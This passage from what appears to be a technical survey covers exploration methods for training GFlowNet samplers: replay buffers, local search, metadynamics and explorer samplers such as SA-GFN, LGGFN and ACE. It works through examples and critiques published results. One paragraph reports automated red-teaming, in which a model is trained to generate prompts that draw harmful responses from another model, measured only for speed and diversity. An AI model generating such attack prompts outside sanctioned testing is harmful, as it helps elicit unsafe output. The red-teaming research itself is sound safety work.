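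The rule for choosing objects from a replay buffer strongly affects training. Suppose a buffer holds 10 objects with a reward of 10 and 90 with a reward of 1. Uniform sampling fills an average of 10 percent of the replayed batch with high-reward objects, while sampling in proportion to reward fills 53 percent. Shen and colleagues instead proposed prioritized replay training, which takes a fixed share of the batch from the best objects and the rest from the others. *Local Search GFlowNets* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2023) took half the batch from the top 10 percent, so training repeats each top object nine times as often as each of the others. This ratio depends only on how the rewards rank, so it would be the same if the best rewards were 1,000.

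Selection by loss favours objects with large squared residuals. It follows prioritized experience replay, a reinforcement learning method that repeats the samples with the largest prediction errors. A squared residual can be large because the model gives an object too much probability or too little, so many of the selected objects may have low reward. Selection for diversity favours objects unlike the others in the buffer.

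### Modes that replay can and cannot recover

Replay can break the feedback loop for any mode in the buffer. Suppose a sampler has found a mode but now produces it only once in a million paths. If one of the mode's objects is among 1,000 in the buffer, and half of each batch comes from the buffer at random, that object appears on average once in every 2,000 training paths. Training on its large negative residual then raises the mode's probability.

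Replay does not directly add modes that the sampler has never produced. If a target has four equal modes and the buffer holds objects from only three, the loss can fall close to zero while the total variation distance between the sampler and the target is 0.25. Replay may still help indirectly, because a policy that has learned the stored objects well may generalize to a new mode that shares parts with them.

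Replay also trains the network more on the stored objects, which, like other off-policy data, biases a network that cannot fit every reward. If the batch holds only high-reward objects, the sampler can put its leftover probability on low-reward ones, as on the four-cell grid. Adding new paths and some low-reward objects to the batch reduces this risk.

### Early tests of replay by reward

Vemgal and colleagues compared training without replay, replay of randomly chosen paths, and replay that favours high rewards. Their first test was a four-dimensional hypergrid of side 8 with 16 modes and R0 = 0.001. In the replay runs, each batch had 16 new paths and 16 stored ones. At least on this grid, which has only 4,096 cells and modes only a few moves apart, reward-based replay found all the modes soonest, and its L1 distance to the target distribution also fell fastest.

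They also checked whether the larger batch explained the gain. Doubling the new paths from 16 to 32, without replay, slowed mode discovery for the same number of states visited, while increasing the replayed paths from 4 to 16 sped it up.

On a molecule task with about 10^16 states, training with random replay found nearly the same number of modes as training without replay, while replay that favoured high-reward samples found clearly more. However, Vemgal and colleagues counted every molecule with a reward above 0.9 as a mode, so small variants of one molecule could each count as a separate mode. They did not measure the distance to the target distribution on this task.

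Shen and colleagues proposed their method to correct a different fault, the excess probability on low-reward objects. On the sEH molecule task, ordinary trajectory balance found 140 modes by round 10,000, while their full method found 867. The full method also included relative edge flows and the guide, so it is unknown how much of this gain came from replay.

When letters were added only at the end of the SIX6 strings, prioritized replay made training about six times faster but did not improve the final result. The average reward levelled off at 96.9 percent of its correct value after 8,000 rounds, compared with 97.3 percent after 50,000 rounds without replay.

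### Choosing a varied buffer

A buffer that favours high rewards can fill with near-duplicates. Wang and colleagues proposed submodular replay, or SubM, to prevent this. After each new batch, the program combines it with the old buffer and chooses the set S of fixed size that maximizes

Σ quality(x) + λ₁ Σ max sim(v, x) + λ₂ Σ α_b·log(1 + c_b).

The first sum adds up the quality of the chosen items, which includes their reward. The second adds up the similarity of every candidate v, chosen or not, to the closest item in S. The third counts the chosen items in each length range b, where c_b is the count and α_b is the range's weight.

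Suppose there are two places for three candidates. A and A′ have a similarity of 0.9, and B has a similarity of 0.1 to each. Choosing A and A′ makes the second sum 1 + 1 + 0.1 = 2.1, while choosing A and B makes it 1 + 0.9 + 1 = 2.9. If all three have the same length, A′ replaces B only if its quality exceeds B's by more than 0.8λ₁. The length term has diminishing returns. With a weight of 1, the first item in a length range adds 0.69 and the tenth adds 0.10.

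"Submodular" refers to these diminishing returns, in which an item adds less value to a set that already contains similar ones. Submodularity guarantees that a greedy method, which repeatedly adds the item with the largest gain, comes close to the best possible choice. Wang and colleagues report that the greedy method takes about 10 milliseconds per update.

They tested the buffers on their arithmetic task, using trajectory balance and their own loss, RapTB, which gives extra credit to early tokens. The standard buffer is the reward-based one that earlier work used for language models, and the last buffer draws on the complete list of correct expressions.

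| Buffer | Loss | Different correct expressions | KL(target‖model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Trajectory balance | 5 | 11.40 |
| Standard | RapTB | 247 | 4.48 |
| Prioritized replay training | Trajectory balance | 104 | 7.80 |
| Prioritized replay training | RapTB | 129 | 5.54 |
| SubM | Trajectory balance | 642 | 0.44 |
| SubM | RapTB | 1,337 | 0.62 |
| Complete list | Trajectory balance | 5,198 | 0.07 |
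| Complete list | RapTB | 5,221 | 0.06 |

SubM can choose only among expressions the model has produced. With trajectory balance, the gap between its 642 expressions and the 5,198 from the complete list therefore gives an idea of how much the model failed to discover.

With SubM, RapTB found twice as many expressions as trajectory balance, but its divergence from the target was higher. When Wang and colleagues combined SubM with subtrajectory balance, only 6.1 percent of outputs were correct. If the divergence covered the model's full output, KL(target‖model) would be at least log(1/0.061), or 2.8, but they report 0.286. The reported divergences must therefore compare something narrower, perhaps only the correct expressions or the frequencies of individual tokens.

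On the molecule task, Wang and colleagues also tested each part of SubM separately, using RapTB in every run.

| Buffer | Average score | Chemical diversity | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.740 | 0.860 | 6.1 |
| SubM, reward only | 0.878 | 0.884 | 8.1 |
| SubM, diversity only | 0.741 | 0.942 | 5.5 |
| SubM, length only | 0.773 | 0.885 | 6.6 |
| SubM, all three | 0.844 | 0.898 | 7.4 |

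The reward term gave the highest scores and the diversity term gave the greatest variety, so the weights partly determine what the model generates. A correct sampler would have a single value for each measure, and these five models differ too much for all of them to be close to those values. The correct values are unknown, so the table can't show which model is closest.

### Replay across many machines

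Replay also allows sampling and training to run at the same time. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman et al., 2025) uses this to fine-tune language models, where generating text takes much longer than training on it. With 16 processors, 15 generate responses using slightly outdated copies of the model and send them to a shared buffer. The other processor trains the model and sends the latest version to the 15 at regular intervals.

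The trainer chooses some responses by recency and others by reward. Bartoldson and colleagues warn that training only on high-reward responses can cause mode collapse. They tested three values of m, the fraction chosen by recency, on summarizing Reddit posts. A separate reward model preferred the trained model's summaries 67 percent of the time at m = 0.4, 82 percent at 0.5 and 80 percent at 0.6. Training therefore needed a fair share of recent data, though these preference rates measure the quality of the summaries, not their coverage.

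The method estimates log Z for each prompt by averaging log R − log P_F over a group of responses, instead of learning Z as a parameter. If every response in the group comes from one mode and the model gives them the right relative probabilities, all the residuals are zero, regardless of how much total probability the model gives that mode. Adding a stored response from a neglected mode to the group would reveal the error. For example, if two responses should have equal probability but the model gives them 0.9 and 0.0001, their residuals are +4.6 and −4.6.

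Bartoldson and colleagues measured diversity in automated red-teaming, where one model writes prompts meant to draw harmful responses from another. Diversity is the average cosine distance between prompts. The table shows their results with GPT-2, a small language model.

| Training | Hours | Successful prompts | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GFlowNet, 1 processor | 11.9 | 96.6% | 0.65 |
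| Asynchronous, 4 processors | 1.7 | 94.5% | 0.42 |
| Asynchronous, 16 processors | 2.5 | 96.0% | 0.45 |
| Asynchronous, 64 processors | 2.9 | 97.6% | 0.49 |

The asynchronous method was four to seven times faster, and its prompts became more diverse with more searchers. But even with 64 processors, they were less diverse than those of the ordinary GFlowNet. With a larger model, Llama 3.2 1B, diversity rose from 0.32 to 0.35. A larger buffer, which kept more old data, raised diversity to 0.37 but lowered the success rate from 98.1 to 94.8 percent. All the searchers use nearly the same policy, so they tend to miss the same modes.

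### One round of local search

Replay reuses known objects without changing them. The method of Kim and colleagues also searches for better objects near those it has just sampled. It undoes the last K steps of an object with the backward policy, then rebuilds the object with K new steps from the forward policy.

The default K for a string of length L is (L + 1)/2, rounded down. Suppose the sampler has built the string GATT, which has a reward of 4. The string has four letters, so K is 2. The backward policy removes the two Ts, leaving GA. The forward policy then adds C on the right and T on the left to make TGAC, which has a reward of 9.

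The program now decides which string to start from in the next round. The deterministic rule accepts the new string only if its reward is higher, so it accepts TGAC. The stochastic rule comes from the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, and accepts a new object x′ with probability

min(1, R(x′)·q(x|x′) / [R(x)·q(x′|x)]),

where q(x′|x) is the probability of undoing x and rebuilding it as x′ by the particular steps taken. Suppose the backward policy removes either end letter with equal probability, so any particular order of two removals has probability 0.25. If the forward policy takes the steps from GA to TGAC with probability 0.06 and those from GA to GATT with probability 0.02, the acceptance probability is

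(9 × 0.25 × 0.02) / (4 × 0.25 × 0.06) = 0.75.

The rule sometimes rejects the better string because the sampler takes the steps leading to that string three times as often as those leading to GATT, while the string's reward is only 2.25 times as high. In a balanced sampler the two ratios would match, and the rule would accept every proposal. The paper's printed formula swaps the two q terms. With a balanced sampler, that version would accept a drop in reward with probability (R(x′)/R(x))², which favours high rewards.

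Kim and colleagues use the deterministic rule by default. They add both accepted and rejected objects to the buffer and train with prioritized replay. Each round starts with 4 new samples and revises each one 7 times, which takes 32 reward calculations in total. The ordinary GFlowNets in their comparison draw 32 new samples per round instead.

### Why local search stays near known modes

A rebuilt object always keeps part of the original. If a sampler builds eight-letter strings by adding one letter to either end at each step, undoing K steps leaves a block of 8 − K letters, which the new string must contain. The search can reach another mode in one round only if K is large enough to return to a partial object that both modes share.

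The table gives the chance of reaching each of two other strings from AAAACCCC in one round, assuming both policies choose at random. AAAACCGG shares six consecutive letters with the original, and GGAATTTT shares two.

| Method | AAAACCGG | GGAATTTT |
|---|---|---|
| Local search, K = 2 | 1 in 256 | 0 |
| Local search, K = 4 (default) | 1 in 1,237 | 0 |
| Local search, K = 6 | 1 in 13,820 | 1 in 50,840 |
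| New sample from scratch | 1 in 65,536 | 1 in 65,536 |

With the default setting, local search finds the nearby string 53 times as often as sampling from scratch does, but it can't reach the distant string in a single round. With K = 6, it can reach the distant string, but it finds it only slightly more often than sampling from scratch does.

K may have to be large. On the 128×128 hypergrid, for example, one high-reward region lies to the lower right and another to the upper left. Undoing a step means moving left or down, so a search that starts in the lower-right region must undo nearly 80 steps before it can turn towards the other. The forward policy must then give enough probability to nearly 80 upward moves. A sampler that has collapsed onto the lower-right mode will usually return there instead.

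Repeating local search with a small K does not solve the problem of crossing low-reward gaps. Under the deterministic rule, each accepted object must have a higher reward than the last, so the search cannot cross a gap. The stochastic rule allows the reward to drop, but a well-trained forward policy rarely proposes a low-reward object, and if a poorly trained policy proposes one too often, the rule usually rejects it. A single round with a large K avoids this problem because the partial objects along the way have no reward of their own.

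Kim and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they varied K on an RNA task with 14-letter strings. Raising K made the samples more diverse but lowered their rewards. They found the most modes at K = 4, below the default of 7.

### Results of local search

Kim and colleagues tested local search with four losses on two molecule tasks (QM9 and sEH), the eight-letter SIX6 task and three RNA-binding tasks. All methods used prioritized replay, relative edge flows and the same number of reward calculations, so the differences come from local search. Each cell in the first table gives the sampler's average reward as a percentage of the correct value, before and after adding local search. Uniform trajectory balance uses a backward policy that gives all predecessors equal probability.

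| Loss | QM9 | sEH | SIX6 | RNA1 | RNA2 | RNA3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance | 97.8 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 85.6 → 97.1 | 33.5 → 87.3 | 21.9 → 56.6 | 32.7 → 75.8 |
| Trajectory balance, uniform | 97.0 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 84.6 → 97.7 | 33.5 → 88.0 | 21.8 → 56.9 | 32.5 → 74.3 |
| Subtrajectory balance | 93.5 → 100 | 99.0 → 100 | 76.5 → 76.5 | 29.4 → 41.2 | 28.2 → 25.0 | 18.8 → 21.2 |
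| Detailed balance | 93.2 → 95.4 | 95.3 → 93.8 | 77.6 → 75.6 | 28.3 → 29.9 | 17.0 → 18.2 | 17.3 → 17.7 |

The second table gives the number of modes found during training for three of the losses.

| Loss | QM9 | sEH | SIX6 | RNA1 | RNA2 | RNA3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance | 699 → 793 | 706 → 5,228 | 320 → 316 | 10 → 32 | 6 → 27 | 6 → 18 |
| Trajectory balance, uniform | 701 → 793 | 676 → 4,831 | 316 → 317 | 10 → 33 | 8 → 31 | 7 → 19 |
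| Subtrajectory balance | 665 → 787 | 336 → 2,434 | 309 → 314 | 6 → 16 | 5 → 13 | 4 → 7 |

Local search helped most with trajectory balance on the RNA tasks, which have 268 million possible strings and where training evaluated 160,000. It helped much less with detailed balance, and sometimes lowered the average reward. Kim and colleagues also report that local search with trajectory balance found more modes than three reinforcement learning methods and a Markov chain method designed for molecules.

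Mode count and average reward do not always rise together. On SIX6, trajectory balance found about as many modes with local search as without it, but its average reward rose from 85.6 to 97.1 percent of the correct value. On the second RNA task, subtrajectory balance found more than twice as many modes with local search, but its average reward fell. Neither measure establishes that the sampler matches its target. Kim and colleagues cap the reward score at 100, which hides any excess of high-reward objects, and their mode count includes modes that the final sampler may no longer produce.

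Another experiment on QM9 varied the balance between new samples and revisions, keeping the total at 32 reward calculations per training round. Thirty-two new samples with no revisions found 699 modes, two new samples with 15 revisions each found 800, and one new sample with 31 revisions found 793. The fraction of unique samples fell slightly, from 0.98 to 0.95. QM9 has only 58,765 possible molecules, fewer than the 64,000 reward calculations in each run, so the result may not apply where modes are far apart in a much larger space.

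The choice of acceptance rule made little difference. On sEH, the 100 best samples had an average reward of 6.87 and a diversity of 0.29 with the deterministic rule, compared with 6.84 and 0.30 with the stochastic rule. Kim and colleagues warn that local search depends on the quality of the backward policy. They suggest adding random steps to that policy if the search rejects too many proposals.

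### Changing one component at a time

da Silva, Mesquita and Lahlou (2026), in *Particle GFlowNets*, use a similar search to make training faster. Their program keeps a group of finished objects. At each step, it removes one component from every object with the backward policy and adds a new one with the forward policy. This takes a fixed number of network evaluations regardless of the object's size, while building a new object from scratch takes one for every step.

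The search explores slowly because each object differs from the last by only one component. Da Silva and colleagues therefore compare the variation within and between chains using the Gelman-Rubin statistic, which is close to 1 when the chains behave like independent samples. When the statistic exceeds 1.1, the program replaces the objects with new samples from the current policy.

They tested these restarts on a task where the sampler chooses 64 elements out of 128. Each element k has a utility u(k), and a set's reward is the product of its elements' utilities. There are about 2.4 × 10^37 possible sets, but a short calculation gives Z exactly. Let Z(k, i) be the total reward of all sets of i elements from the first k. A set drawn from the first k + 1 elements either leaves out the last one or includes it, so

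Z(k+1, i) = Z(k, i) + u(k+1)·Z(k, i−1).

A similar calculation gives the correct probability that each element appears in a sample. Da Silva and colleagues compared these probabilities with the sampler's and found that the error fell much faster with restarts. Slow exploration was therefore a problem even though this reward has no low-reward gaps.

Checking how often each element appears tests the distribution more directly than counting modes, but a sampler can pass this check and still miss almost every set. If sets contain 64 of 128 elements and all utilities are equal, each element should appear half the time. A sampler that alternates between one set and the set of the other 64 elements would satisfy this exactly. Restarts use the current policy, so they can't recover a mode that the policy has lost.

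### Pushing the search away from known modes

Phillips and Cipcigan (2024), in *MetaGFN*, argue that local search, Thompson sampling and added noise all tend to remain stuck in known modes. Their method works on continuous spaces and adapts metadynamics, a technique from molecular simulation. It treats the reward r(x) as a landscape with height

V(x) = −(1/β)·log r(x),

where β is a temperature setting. High-reward regions are valleys in this landscape. A simulated particle moves through it, and at regular intervals the program adds a small bump at the particle's position. The bumps gradually fill the valley until the particle can escape to another one. The points it visits then supply training data for the GFlowNet.

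Adding bumps crosses low-reward gaps efficiently because the height of a barrier depends on the logarithm of the reward. If the reward in the gap is 25,000 times lower than in the mode and β is 1, the barrier is 10.1 units high, and filling the valley takes about 100 bumps of height 0.1 at each spot. If the reward in the gap were another ten times lower, each spot would need only 23 more bumps. The total also depends on the valley's width, since the bumps have to cover all of it.

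Ordinary metadynamics needs the gradient of the reward, which is often unavailable. Phillips and Cipcigan estimate it from a smoothed record of the rewards seen so far. They store this record and the bumps on a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the method uses only a few summary coordinates, such as the rotation angles along a molecule's backbone. The bumps cannot separate two modes that have the same summary coordinates. Phillips and Cipcigan report that the method found more distant modes than earlier exploration methods in several continuous problems, including the shapes of the small molecule alanine dipeptide.

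Strings and graphs do not allow the smooth movement this method requires. *Genetic-guided GFlowNets for Sample Efficient Molecular Optimization* (2024) instead explores with a genetic algorithm, which combines parts of two parent molecules and makes small random changes, or mutations. Combining parents can reach more distant objects than undoing a few steps can. For example, AAAACCCC and GGAATTTT share only two consecutive letters, but combining them can produce AAAATTTT, which shares four with the first and six with the second. Most of the material still comes from objects already found, and mutations add new parts only gradually.

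The paper compares methods on 23 tasks by the average score of their ten best molecules after a given number of reward calculations. This is a suitable measure of how quickly a method finds good molecules, but a method could score well even if all ten came from the same mode.

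## Training further samplers to find what the first one misses

Replay and local search depend on objects that the sampler has already produced, and adding a novelty bonus to the sampler's reward changes the distribution it learns. Another approach is to train a second sampler, the explorer, on a separate reward. The main sampler learns from both samplers' paths but still uses the true reward R(x), so its target distribution doesn't change. *GFlowNet Foundations* briefly suggested giving such an explorer a high reward where the main sampler's loss is large.

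A typical round of training goes as follows:

- Both samplers draw paths, and the program calculates R(x) for every finished object.
- The main sampler trains on all the paths with R(x) as the reward.
- The explorer trains on its own paths with its own reward.

### An explorer that seeks novelty

In Sibling Augmented GFlowNets, or SA-GFN, the explorer's reward combines the task reward with novelty. Madan, Lamb and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Exploration through Sibling Augmented GFlowNets*, define it for a path τ as

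R_SA(τ) = (R(x)^β₁ + (Σ novelty)^β₂)^β₃.

The sum runs over the states on the path. Novelty is the imitation error that Pan and colleagues used for their bonus, so it is largest for unfamiliar states.

On the hypergrid, Madan and colleagues set β₁ to 0.25 and the other exponents to 1. With their rewards and R0 = 0.0001, a cell in a mode has 40,000 times the reward of a cell between the corners, but β₁ reduces this ratio to 14. If the path to a cell between the corners has a total novelty of 1, the explorer's reward there is 1.1, compared with 1.4 for a familiar cell in a mode. This encourages the explorer to cross the gap. It can cross even where the task reward is zero, because the novelty term is still positive.

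Madan and colleagues trained SA-GFN on up to a million paths, and it found all four modes on two-dimensional grids, while ordinary training and two single-sampler novelty methods found only some of them. SA-GFN also found the most modes on 120-bit sequences, and its ten best molecules had higher rewards and differed more from one another than the ten best from each of the other methods.

The results on their largest grid, which has four dimensions and side 64, are harder to judge. The errors plotted for all methods correspond to a total variation distance of roughly 0.8 or more. Part of this error arises because they estimated the distribution they compared with the target from samples. About a million cells hold most of the reward, and even a million exact samples from the target would miss a third of them.

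### An explorer that seeks the main sampler's errors

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive teachers for amortized samplers*, call the main sampler the Student and the explorer the Teacher. The Teacher's reward is high where the Student has a large loss, particularly on objects that the Student produces too rarely:

log R_AT(x) = E[log(ε + c·δ²)] + γ·log R(x).

Here δ is the Student's residual, ε is a small constant, and γ controls the influence of the task reward. The factor c is 20 if the residual is negative and 1 otherwise, so a residual of −2 counts as 80 and one of +2 as 4. The average is over paths to x drawn from the backward policy, so this reward depends only on the finished object. In practice, the program estimates the average from one path.

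Prioritized replay also repeats objects with a large loss, but only those already in its buffer. The Teacher is a neural network, so it can also generate objects that have never been sampled, if they resemble others with a large loss. Kim and colleagues alternate between the Student, the Teacher and a replay buffer as the source of each training batch. They report better mode coverage and faster training on a synthetic test, two continuous sampling tasks and four biochemical tasks.

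When the Student is correct, every residual is zero and the Teacher's reward becomes ε·R(x)^γ. The Teacher then samples from a flattened version of the target, so it continues to supply varied paths.

Loss-Guided GFlowNets, or LGGFN, use a simpler reward. Malek and colleagues add the main sampler's loss L to the task reward:

R_LG(τ) = R(x) + λ·L(τ).

They usually set λ to 1. This reward treats paths with too much and too little probability alike.

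Loss can guide an explorer across a gap much as novelty does. If the main sampler gives a path a billion times too little probability, the residual is −20.7 and the loss is 429, even when the object at the end has almost no reward. The explorer is therefore drawn to each new stretch of the gap until the main sampler has learned it. Malek and colleagues argue that loss is the better guide because a network may already predict an unfamiliar region correctly. The loss there is then small, so the explorer need not visit it, even though a novelty score might still be high.

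### An explorer that avoids what the main sampler knows

In *Avoid What You Know*, Dall'Antonia and colleagues object that novelty and loss are neural network errors that share no natural scale with the task reward. An explorer that combines them can still sample many paths in regions the main sampler has learned well. Their method, Adaptive Complementary Exploration (ACE), removes those regions from the explorer's target.

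ACE compares each object's reward with the reward implied by the main sampler, R̂(x) = Z·P_T(x), where Z is the learned estimate. For a chosen threshold α, an object is

- over-allocated if R̂(x) ≥ α·R(x),
- under-allocated if R̂(x) < α·R(x).

The explorer has its own forward policy P∇, backward policy P_B∇ and total Z∇. Its loss on a path to x is

[log( Z∇·P∇(τ) / (R(x)^β·P_B∇(τ|x)) + I(x) )]²,

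where I(x) is 1 for an over-allocated object and 0 for an under-allocated one. If some object is under-allocated and the loss is zero on every path, the explorer's distribution follows in three steps:

- For an under-allocated object, the logarithm is zero only if the fraction equals 1. This is ordinary trajectory balance with reward R(x)^β.
- For an over-allocated object, the fraction plus 1 must equal 1, so the fraction is zero and the explorer never takes the path.
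- Adding up the paths to each object gives Z∇·P∇(x) = R(x)^β for under-allocated objects and 0 for the rest. Adding up the objects gives Z∇ = Σ R(x)^β, summed over the under-allocated ones.

The explorer therefore samples under-allocated objects in proportion to R(x)^β and produces nothing else.

When training the main sampler, the program gives that sampler's paths the weight w = Z/(Z + Z∇) and the explorer's paths the remaining weight. On the four-cell grid, the sampler that never found the far cell has Z = 55. With β = 1, the explorer always goes to the far cell and has Z∇ = 45, so w is 0.55. The missing cell supplies 45 percent of the weight, which matches its share of the true total.

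When β is below 1, the two totals are in different units. Dall'Antonia and colleagues used β = 0.25 on every task except peptides. At that value, Z∇ in the same example falls to 2.6 and w rises to 0.95. Dividing all the rewards by 100 leaves the target distribution unchanged but lowers w to 0.40, so the weight can depend heavily on an arbitrary choice of scale.

The threshold also determines which errors ACE corrects. The experiments used α = 0.2 or 0.3, so "over-allocated" includes objects with as little as 20 or 30 percent of the probability they should have. The sampler that gives one good cell 70 percent and the other 20 percent has an implied reward of 20 for the second cell. This is well above the threshold of 9 at α = 0.2, so the explorer has nothing to correct. A low threshold leaves moderate errors to on-policy training, which can correct them because it still visits those cells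 often.

### What happens when the main sampler is correct

Dall'Antonia and colleagues prove that training has an equilibrium at which the main sampler is correct, and that α determines how the explorer behaves at that equilibrium. A correct main sampler has R̂(x) = R(x) for every object, so the claim is easy to check.

If α is below 1, every object is over-allocated. The explorer can then reach zero loss with any policy by setting Z∇ to 0, which makes w equal to 1, and the main sampler trains only on its own paths. If the main sampler has lost a mode completely, its implied reward for that mode is zero. The mode is therefore under-allocated, and the explorer's best response is to sample it, so the main sampler cannot be at equilibrium.

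If α is above 1, every object is under-allocated, and the explorer samples the whole space in proportion to R(x)^β. At β = 1, Z∇ equals Z, so w stays at one half. The main sampler remains correct, but half its training weight always comes from an explorer with the same distribution.

The result at exactly α = 1 is sensitive to small errors. On the four-cell grid, lowering the far cell's probability from 0.45 to 0.44 makes that cell under-allocated, and with β = 1 the weight w drops from 1 to 0.69. The same error has no effect at α = 0.2.

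These results hold for perfect training. Real training classifies each object from a single estimate of R̂(x), based on one path, so noise can put an object in the wrong set. Dall'Antonia and colleagues also prove that if both samplers have collapsed onto the same objects, the expected update pushes the explorer towards everything else. But this update is small when the explorer is unlikely to leave the known region. If one binary choice leads out of the region with probability p, the size of the update is about 0.69p, or 6.9 × 10^−7 when p is 10^−6. Dall'Antonia and colleagues add random steps to the explorer's paths, but these help only if a few of them are enough to reach a new region.

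In the paper's experiments, ACE fit the target most closely on a 16×16 grid and on lazy random walks. On a peptide task with about 10^13 possible sequences, it found roughly ten times as many sequences with high predicted activity as the other methods, though the next section returns to peptides with equal budgets. The count includes every such sequence found during training, so it does not measure the final distribution.

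### What each explorer finds attractive

The table compares the four rewards on the same objects, with an exponent of 0.25 for SA-GFN and ACE, γ = 0.5, λ = 1 and an ACE threshold of 0.3. Total novelty is assumed to be 1 on paths to missed objects and 0 elsewhere. Only the ratios within a column matter, because each explorer samples in proportion to its reward.

| Object | R(x) | Residual | SA-GFN | Adaptive Teacher | LGGFN | ACE |
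|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned mode | 10 | 0 | 1.8 | near 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Missed mode | 10 | −10 | 2.8 | 6,325 | 110 | 1.8 |
| Missed poor object | 0.01 | −10 | 1.3 | 200 | 100 | 0.3 |
| Poor object sampled too often | 0.01 | +2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 4 | 0 |

LGGFN's explorer gets almost as much reward for reaching a missed low-reward object as for reaching a missed mode. Low-reward objects usually far outnumber good ones, so most of the explorer's early paths may lead to them. The Adaptive Teacher's reward is 32 times higher for the missed mode than for the missed low-reward object because it multiplies the loss by a power of the object's reward. On a hypergrid, visiting low-reward cells often has some use because the path to the next corner passes through them.

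### Comparing the explorers on the hypergrid

Malek and colleagues compared three of the designs against on-policy training on sparse hypergrids. The table gives their distances converted to TV, again on the assumption that they are averages over cells.

| Grid | On-policy | SA-GFN | LGGFN | Adaptive Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 0.75 | 0.033 | 0.027 | 0.037 |
| 64×64 | 0.75 | 0.051 | 0.044 | 0.045 |
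| 80×80 | 0.75 | 0.056 | 0.050 | |
| 96×96 | 0.75 | 0.053 | 0.049 | |
| 128×128 | 0.75 | 0.058 | 0.068 | 0.075 |
| 144×144 | 0.75 | 0.028 | 0.027 | |
| 4×4×4×4 | 0.014 | 0.022 | 0.014 | |
| 8×8×8×8 | 0.85 | 0.056 | 0.043 | |
| 16×16×16×16 | 0.94 | 0.070 | 0.070 | |

With each of the three explorers, a sampler that had lost most of the target distribution reaches a total variation (TV) error of a few percent. This is some of the clearest evidence for any exploration method, because TV depends on the proportions of the modes as well as how many the sampler finds.

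The choice of explorer matters much less. On the 128×128 grid, the means differ by no more than 0.017, while the standard deviations over three runs were 0.008 for SA-GFN, 0.017 for LGGFN and 0.029 for the Adaptive Teacher. Malek and colleagues say that LGGFN outperforms the Adaptive Teacher, but these runs can't establish a difference. On the smallest grid, where ordinary training already works, adding a second sampler doesn't help.

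The main sampler in LGGFN trains on two batches in every round, its own and the explorer's. An on-policy run with the same number of rounds may therefore have trained on only half as many paths. This difference is unlikely to explain a fall from 0.75 to 0.05, since on-policy runs on these grids had settled on a single corner. The comparison leaves out ε-noise and replay, so it doesn't show how much a second sampler adds to those methods, which need less compute.

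### Counting balanced sequences

The designs differ more clearly on the balanced-parenthesis task. Malek and colleagues drew samples from each trained sampler and counted the distinct balanced sequences of full length. The number in brackets is the error in the total probability of such sequences.

| Length | On-policy | SA-GFN | LGGFN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 23 (0.92) | 473 (0.63) | 1,425 (0.01) |
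| 24 | 15,309 (0.01) | 7,387 (0.05) | 7,770 (0.01) |
| 32 | 23 (0.92) | 4,392 (0.45) | 7,805 (0.02) |
| 40 | 89 (0.99) | 102 (0.98) | 7,746 (0.02) |
| 48 | 54 (0.99) | 35 (0.99) | 7,553 (0.05) |

At length 24, on-policy training appears to find twice as many sequences as LGGFN. The paper gives 16,000 draws for every method, but the counts suggest that the methods did not draw equal numbers. If a sampler makes N draws evenly from M sequences, the expected number of distinct ones is

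M·(1 − e^(−N/M)).

There are 208,012 balanced sequences of length 24. If 1 percent of the output is invalid, the formula gives about 15,250 distinct sequences for 16,000 draws, which is close to the on-policy count, and 7,771 for 8,000 draws, which almost exactly matches LGGFN's count.

The results at other lengths also suggest that LGGFN had 8,000 draws. At length 16, a sampler that draws every sequence with equal probability would find about 1,425 of the 1,430 sequences in 8,000 draws, and practically all of them in 16,000. At lengths 32 to 48, there are so many possible sequences that repeats should be rare, and LGGFN's counts are again close to 8,000 times the valid fraction. So the two methods probably did equally well at length 24. If on-policy training also had 16,000 draws at the other lengths, LGGFN's advantage there would be larger with equal draws.

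The formula also serves as a test of coverage. At lengths 16 and 24, LGGFN's counts match those expected from a sampler that produces all balanced sequences about equally often. The test reveals little at length 48, because there are 1.3 trillion balanced sequences and a sampler confined to one in a thousand of them would still produce almost no repeats in 8,000 draws.

On-policy training failed at length 16 but succeeded at length 24, even though the task should be easier at length 16. Its entries for lengths 16 and 32 are identical, including their standard deviations, so one of them may be a copying error. SA-GFN's count at length 16 has a standard deviation of 640, larger than its mean, which suggests that one of the three runs succeeded and the other two collapsed. At lengths 40 and 48, SA-GFN did no better than on-policy training.

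Malek and colleagues expected loss to work better than novelty here, because a network can learn the rule for matching brackets. The results at the longer lengths support this expectation.

Their Bayesian-network results differ much less between methods. They claim an advantage for LGGFN from nine nodes upwards, but at 13 nodes the expected number of wrong arrows was 64.2 for on-policy training, 63.3 for SA-GFN and 63.0 for LGGFN, with standard deviations of 3 to 4.5. Scores for separating real arrows from absent ones were 0.56, 0.55 and 0.57, in the same order, where guessing would score 0.5. At five nodes, on-policy training had the best average on this measure, 0.72 compared with 0.57 for LGGFN. The published version of Malek and colleagues' paper adds biological sequence design and reports an advantage for LGGFN there too.

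### Why independent copies can fail together

Several samplers can also cover the target together. The simplest approach is to train ordinary GFlowNets from different random starting points, which works only if they miss different parts of the target. *Hierarchical Cooperative GFlowNets* (2026) tested three independent samplers on a 31×31 version of Rings, using exact terminal probabilities. In each of three repetitions, all three samplers settled on the inner ring. Together they gave the distant ring a probability below 1.1 × 10^−10, compared with 0.77 for the paper's own method, in which a classifier assigns each sampler a region.

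No choice of weights could have made a mixture of the independent samplers cover the regions they all missed, because a mixture can't give a region more probability than the highest any of its samplers gives it. All the samplers start near the inner ring and have to cross the same gap, so varying their starting parameters does little to change which regions they miss.

Even when copies find different modes, combining them correctly is difficult. For example, if two modes each have a total reward of 50, and two samplers have found the first mode while a third has found the second, each sampler has learned Z = 50. Choosing among the samplers in proportion to Z gives the first mode two thirds of the probability instead of half, because that mode's reward is counted twice.

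### Fitting the reward that remains

Dall'Antonia and colleagues proposed Boosted GFlowNets, which train samplers one after another, each on the reward that the earlier ones have not captured. In the simplest form, this remaining reward is R(x) minus the reward implied by the earlier samplers.

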